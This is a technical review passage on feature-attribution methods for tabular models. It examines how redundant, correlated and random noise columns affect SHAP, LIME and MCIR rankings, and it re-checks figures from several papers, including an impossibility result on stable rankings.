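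The MCIR score uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each feature, U is the information about the model's output that the feature adds once a few closely related features, its neighbours, are known. J is the information about the output that the feature and its neighbours provide together. The score is 2U/(U + J), which is 0 when the neighbours make the feature completely redundant.

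The table shows how much attribution the original feature kept and how much the ranking of the original features changed. The ranking measure is 1 minus Kendall's tau, so 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal.

| | MCIR | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's share of all attribution, 1 copy | 64% | 41% | 48% |
| Original's share of all attribution, 8 copies | 51% | 5% | 19% |
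| Original's share among itself and its 8 copies | 85% | 15% | 39% |
| Change in ranking, 1 copy | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Change in ranking, 8 copies | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Change in ranking, 16 copies | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Change in ranking, 32 copies | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

On real phone sensor data, the original feature's share of total attribution fell in much the same way. With eight copies, it was 50 per cent for MCIR and 6 per cent for SHAP.

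SHAP's low figures aren't necessarily errors. If a forest uses nine nearly identical columns equally, each should get 11 per cent of their joint attribution, which is close to the 15 per cent that SHAP gave the original. A method scores well in this experiment if it keeps the attribution on the original column, whether or not the forest relied on that column. With exact copies, no method could identify the original from the data. The paper acknowledges this, and notes that if the original and its copy count as each other's neighbours, both MCIR scores fall to zero as the copy becomes exact. A method needs an asymmetric rule or outside knowledge to keep the attribution on one of them.

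Splitting the credit doesn't fully explain the table either. Dividing SHAP's first share by its share within the family shows that the original and its copies together had about 53 per cent of all attribution with one copy but only 35 per cent with eight. Splitting alone would have left this total unchanged. The ranking also changed more than splitting would explain. The target depends on four features, which form six pairs. If the ranking covers just those four, a change of 1.33 means four pairs swapped. Moving one feature can swap at most three pairs, so some features without copies must also have changed places with each other.

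A second test in the paper suggests why. It adds 5 to 40 copies to the same kind of data and includes plain mutual information, which scores each feature separately. Extra columns can't affect that score unless the model's output or the sampled rows change. Yet the ranking by mutual information changed by 1.27 to 1.33 with ten or more copies, so retraining or resampling must account for some of the changes. MCIR's ranking, which hadn't changed in the first test, changed by 0.47 to 0.53 in this one.

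How closely the copies match the original feature is also uncertain. The paper describes noise with 2 per cent of the feature's standard deviation, which would give a correlation of 0.9998, but it reports correlations of about 0.98 to 0.995, which would require noise of 10 to 20 per cent. Either way, adding a single near-copy changed the order of the SHAP ranking.

### From redundant columns to random ones

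Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, changed the kind of added feature gradually while keeping the number fixed. Their simulated table had three informative features and seven others of the form

(1 − λ) · (a linear combination of the informative features) + λ · (N(0,1) noise).

At λ = 0 the seven columns are fully redundant, and at λ = 1 they are ordinary noise features. The model was a random forest, and the researchers ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases.

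The weight of evidence measured how strongly the runs supported the claim that the three informative features are the top three. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's odds after the runs to its odds before them. The prior probability was 1/8, and the probability afterwards was the share of runs whose top three were exactly the informative features. For example, if 40 of 50 runs match, the odds rise from 1/7 to 4 and the weight of evidence is ln 28, or 3.3. The score is infinite if every run matches and minus infinity if none does. A random ranking of ten features would match in only about one run in 120, so guessing would typically score below zero.

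When the added columns were mostly redundant, the forest relied on them, so LIME agreed much better with the forest's own feature ranking than with the three informative features. From λ = 0.7 upwards, the two agreement scores converged because the forest had to use the informative features. Conti and colleagues report the same trend for SHAP, whose nearly deterministic rankings gave mostly infinite scores.

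The added columns were still far from pure noise at λ = 0.7. If the two parts of the formula have equal variance, each column has a correlation of about 0.4 with the combination it came from. A test at λ = 1 would have missed the range in which the features that mattered to the forest differed from those that mattered in the data.

Between λ = 0.5 and 0.7, LIME's explanations matched the informative features better than they matched the forest. At λ = 0.65, narrowing LIME's kernel brought the two scores closer. The researchers suspect that the forest's output curves sharply near the cases and that LIME's default neighbourhood is too wide to capture this. If so, the error comes from LIME rather than the forest, and a score based only on the informative features would have counted it as a success.

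In an earlier experiment, described in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated two features between −1 and 1 and a target that depended almost entirely on their product. They then added two redundant features, each a random linear combination of the first two, and two "nuisance" features drawn at random from the same range. After they retrained a small neural network, the redundant features significantly changed the SHAP values. Adding up the contributions of the different kinds of feature did not recover the original explanation.

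The result is only a visual comparison of contour plots, and the retrained network may have learned a different function. There is also reason to expect the contributions not to add up, because once the network can use a mixture of two features, SHAP evaluates it at points where the mixture doesn't match the values of those features, as with x and c above.

Correlation between features doesn't always have this effect. When Barr and colleagues correlated the two informative features without adding columns, SHAP values seemed to shrink. The values returned almost to normal when the researchers explained the same network using background rows from the uncorrelated data. Switching the background rows changed only the average prediction against which SHAP measures each contribution.

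*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of added feature on 12 real datasets: pure normal noise, original features corrupted with normal noise, and products of randomly chosen original features. Several feature selection methods ranked all the columns. Every method put fewer pure noise columns near the top than corrupted columns or products, and the methods agreed with one another most when the added columns were pure noise.

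Random columns were also an easy test for methods that choose a neural network's inputs. With half the columns random, a simple statistical test that examines one feature at a time had an average rank of 2.7 among ten options, against 2.3 for the best two. Ranking a product of features highly isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the product may help the model more than the original features do. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore judged the methods by how well a network predicted from the selected features. The same caution applies to the attention results for TabPFN, where functions of the informative features sometimes took the top ranks instead of the features themselves.

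### Why correlated features have no settled ranking

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that some feature rankings cannot have three desirable properties at once:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j more attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: for every pair, the ranking puts one feature above the other.

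The main assumption is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j gets more attribution in one model and k gets more in another. A complete ranking must place one of them higher, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it places j higher for every model, including one where k gets more attribution, so it isn't faithful to that model. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

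The paper also gives sufficient conditions for the assumption: the two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them in a model gives another allowed model, and training is random and treats features alike. It lists zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem, but the argument doesn't seem to need correlation. Two independent noise features in a refit test are also interchangeable, and either can rank higher after retraining. Correlation affects how much attribution can move. When two noise features swap ranks, their attributions change only slightly, whereas x and its copy can exchange almost all of x's importance.

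For boosted trees, the paper's theory predicts that the dominant feature in a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In the paper's simulations, the ratio at that correlation was only 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for trees of depth 6. The deeper trees already had a ratio of 1.65 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of their imbalance had a cause other than correlation.

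Rankings are most fragile when features are both correlated and similarly important, so high correlation alone doesn't guarantee an unstable ranking. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent over 50 retrained models, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a flip rate of 2 per cent. In a table of 32,581 loans, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important.

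The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over many retrained models and accept ties. That can take a lot of models. For the unstable breast cancer pair, the flip rate was still 30 per cent when each average covered 25 models.

### How common unstable rankings are

The paper's survey covers 77 public datasets. For each, the researchers trained 20 boosted tree models with different seeds and compared SHAP rankings on the same rows. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 that more than 10 per cent of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable.

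| Number of features | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 34 | 35% |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 93% |
| 100 or more | 14 | 93% |

*The Attribution Impossibility* calls 68 per cent a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses an unstable pair. It gives the chance of detecting such a pair as 32 per cent in one place and about 60 per cent in another. Both figures match a binomial calculation for a pair whose true disagreement rate is exactly 10 per cent. The chance that at least three of 20 models disagree is 32 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is 61 per cent. The relevant figure is 32 per cent, because at least three models must disagree to exceed the threshold.

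But the survey can also overcount. A pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset has 30 such pairs and they are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90 per cent. Wider tables usually have more correlated pairs, so this may explain part of the sharp rise with the number of features. The share of correlated pairs that change order would be a better measure for comparing tables of different widths.

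The survey shows that a stable ranking of every feature is unusual in tables with 20 or more columns, even without added noise. It doesn't compare correlated pairs with uncorrelated ones of similar importance, so it can't show how much of the instability comes from correlation.

### Tables that are wide for natural reasons

A further problem with comparing real datasets of different widths is that they also differ in many other ways. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 real classification datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They measured whether explanations matched the model's behaviour, how much they changed when the input changed slightly, and how widely they spread attribution over the features. Explanation quality did not always follow model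 accuracy, and seemed to depend more on the dataset's complexity and feature distributions.

This supports the view that the kind of column matters, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of width. The datasets average about 93 features, but under 40 without the widest one, which has 1,776. With a single dataset that wide, the effect of width can't be separated from the effects of the dataset's subject, sample size and correlations.

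One of the measures also depends on the number of features by construction. Pereira and colleagues measure spread by entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the attribution. Its maximum for d features is ln d, which is 1.4 for 4 features and 7.5 for 1,776. If one feature gets half the attribution and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.2 with 4 features and 4.4 with 1,776. The explanation for the wider table therefore looks more complex by raw entropy but less complex when entropy is divided by its maximum, which gives 0.90 with 4 features and 0.59 with 1,776.

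Real columns also differ from normal noise in ways that have little to do with correlation between features.

With 1,000 rows, a feature whose true correlation with the target is 0.05 is hard to distinguish from noise, since chance correlations are typically about 0.03. But 100 independent features of that strength together explain 25 per cent of the target's variance. A long tail of small attributions may therefore be correct in a real table, whereas a tail spread over synthetic noise features comes from overfitting or estimation error.

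The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. For a skewed feature such as income, the largest may be 11 standard deviations above the mean if the logarithm of income is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the mean, so a skewed feature with even a small accidental weight can dominate the explanation of an extreme case.

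One-hot columns for the same category always add up to 1. Adding a constant to all their weights and subtracting it from the intercept therefore leaves every prediction unchanged but alters each column's Shapley value. The sum of these values stays the same, which is another reason to add up the columns' attributions, as Hameed and colleagues did.

**Shared gaps.** If a doctor orders ten blood tests together or not at all, all ten columns have gaps in the same rows. Even after the gaps are filled with medians, each column still shows whether the patient had the tests. If that fact predicts the outcome, a model can get it from any of the ten columns, the same problem that an exact copy of a feature causes. The 32 datasets offer little evidence on this, since on average only 0.4 per cent of their values were missing and none had more than 8 per cent missing.

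### The case for independent noise

The simplicity of independent noise is also its main advantage. It changes one thing at a time, and in a fixed-model test both versions of SHAP give it zero, whereas they disagree on the value of an unused copy of another feature. A large attribution to an unused noise feature is wrong under any reasonable definition of importance.

Cherepanova and colleagues write that real tables quickly accumulate features that don't help a model, and Grinsztajn and colleagues could remove up to half of the features from real tables with little loss in performance for boosted trees. But Cherepanova and colleagues also note that completely random columns are rare in practice. A useless column in a real table usually repeats other information or measures something irrelevant, and it is still related to other columns.

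A compromise is to shuffle whole rows instead of shuffling each column separately, as Boruta does. The experimenter copies a block of real columns, puts its rows in a random order and attaches the block to the table. Unlike Boruta's shadows, the added columns stay correlated with one another and keep their shared patterns of missing values, but they too lose their connection to the target and the original features. In a fixed-model test, the correct attribution to them is still zero under either version of SHAP. Knockoffs also imitate the correlations with the real features, so their correct attribution is no longer guaranteed to be zero under versions of SHAP that condition on known features.

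### Which results carry over

Results from fixed-model tests carry over best to correlated and redundant features. When SHAP fills in absent features from background rows, the values in an unused column never affect the model's output, so it makes no difference whether they are random numbers or copies of a real feature. KernelSHAP's sampling error is the same in both cases, and so is the number of evaluations needed to reveal the features one at a time. Results for LIME in its usual form also carry over, because it draws each column of its artificial rows separately, even if the real columns are correlated. Distances therefore become nearly equal with 1,000 correlated features, just as with 1,000 noise features.

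Refit tests measure how a model responds to a particular kind of column, and independent noise can make them too harsh or too lenient. They can be too harsh because independent columns produce larger chance correlations than redundant ones. With 1,000 rows, the largest chance correlation between the target and 1,000 independent columns is typically 0.11, but it would be about 0.06 if the columns were near-copies of only ten. Ordinary least squares can still overfit near-copies by combining the tiny differences between them, so 500 near-copies of useless columns explain about half the training variance, just as 500 independent noise features do. Only exact repetition or a penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting.

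Adding independent noise is too weak a test of feature rankings and of how models divide credit. A model can ignore 500 noise features and still divide its weight arbitrarily between two measurements of the same thing. Its SHAP ranking would then pass the padding test but change when the model was retrained. A test on a real wide table would also need to retrain the model several times and compare the total attribution of each correlated group, because in the exact-copy example that total stays fixed while the individual attributions can take any values.
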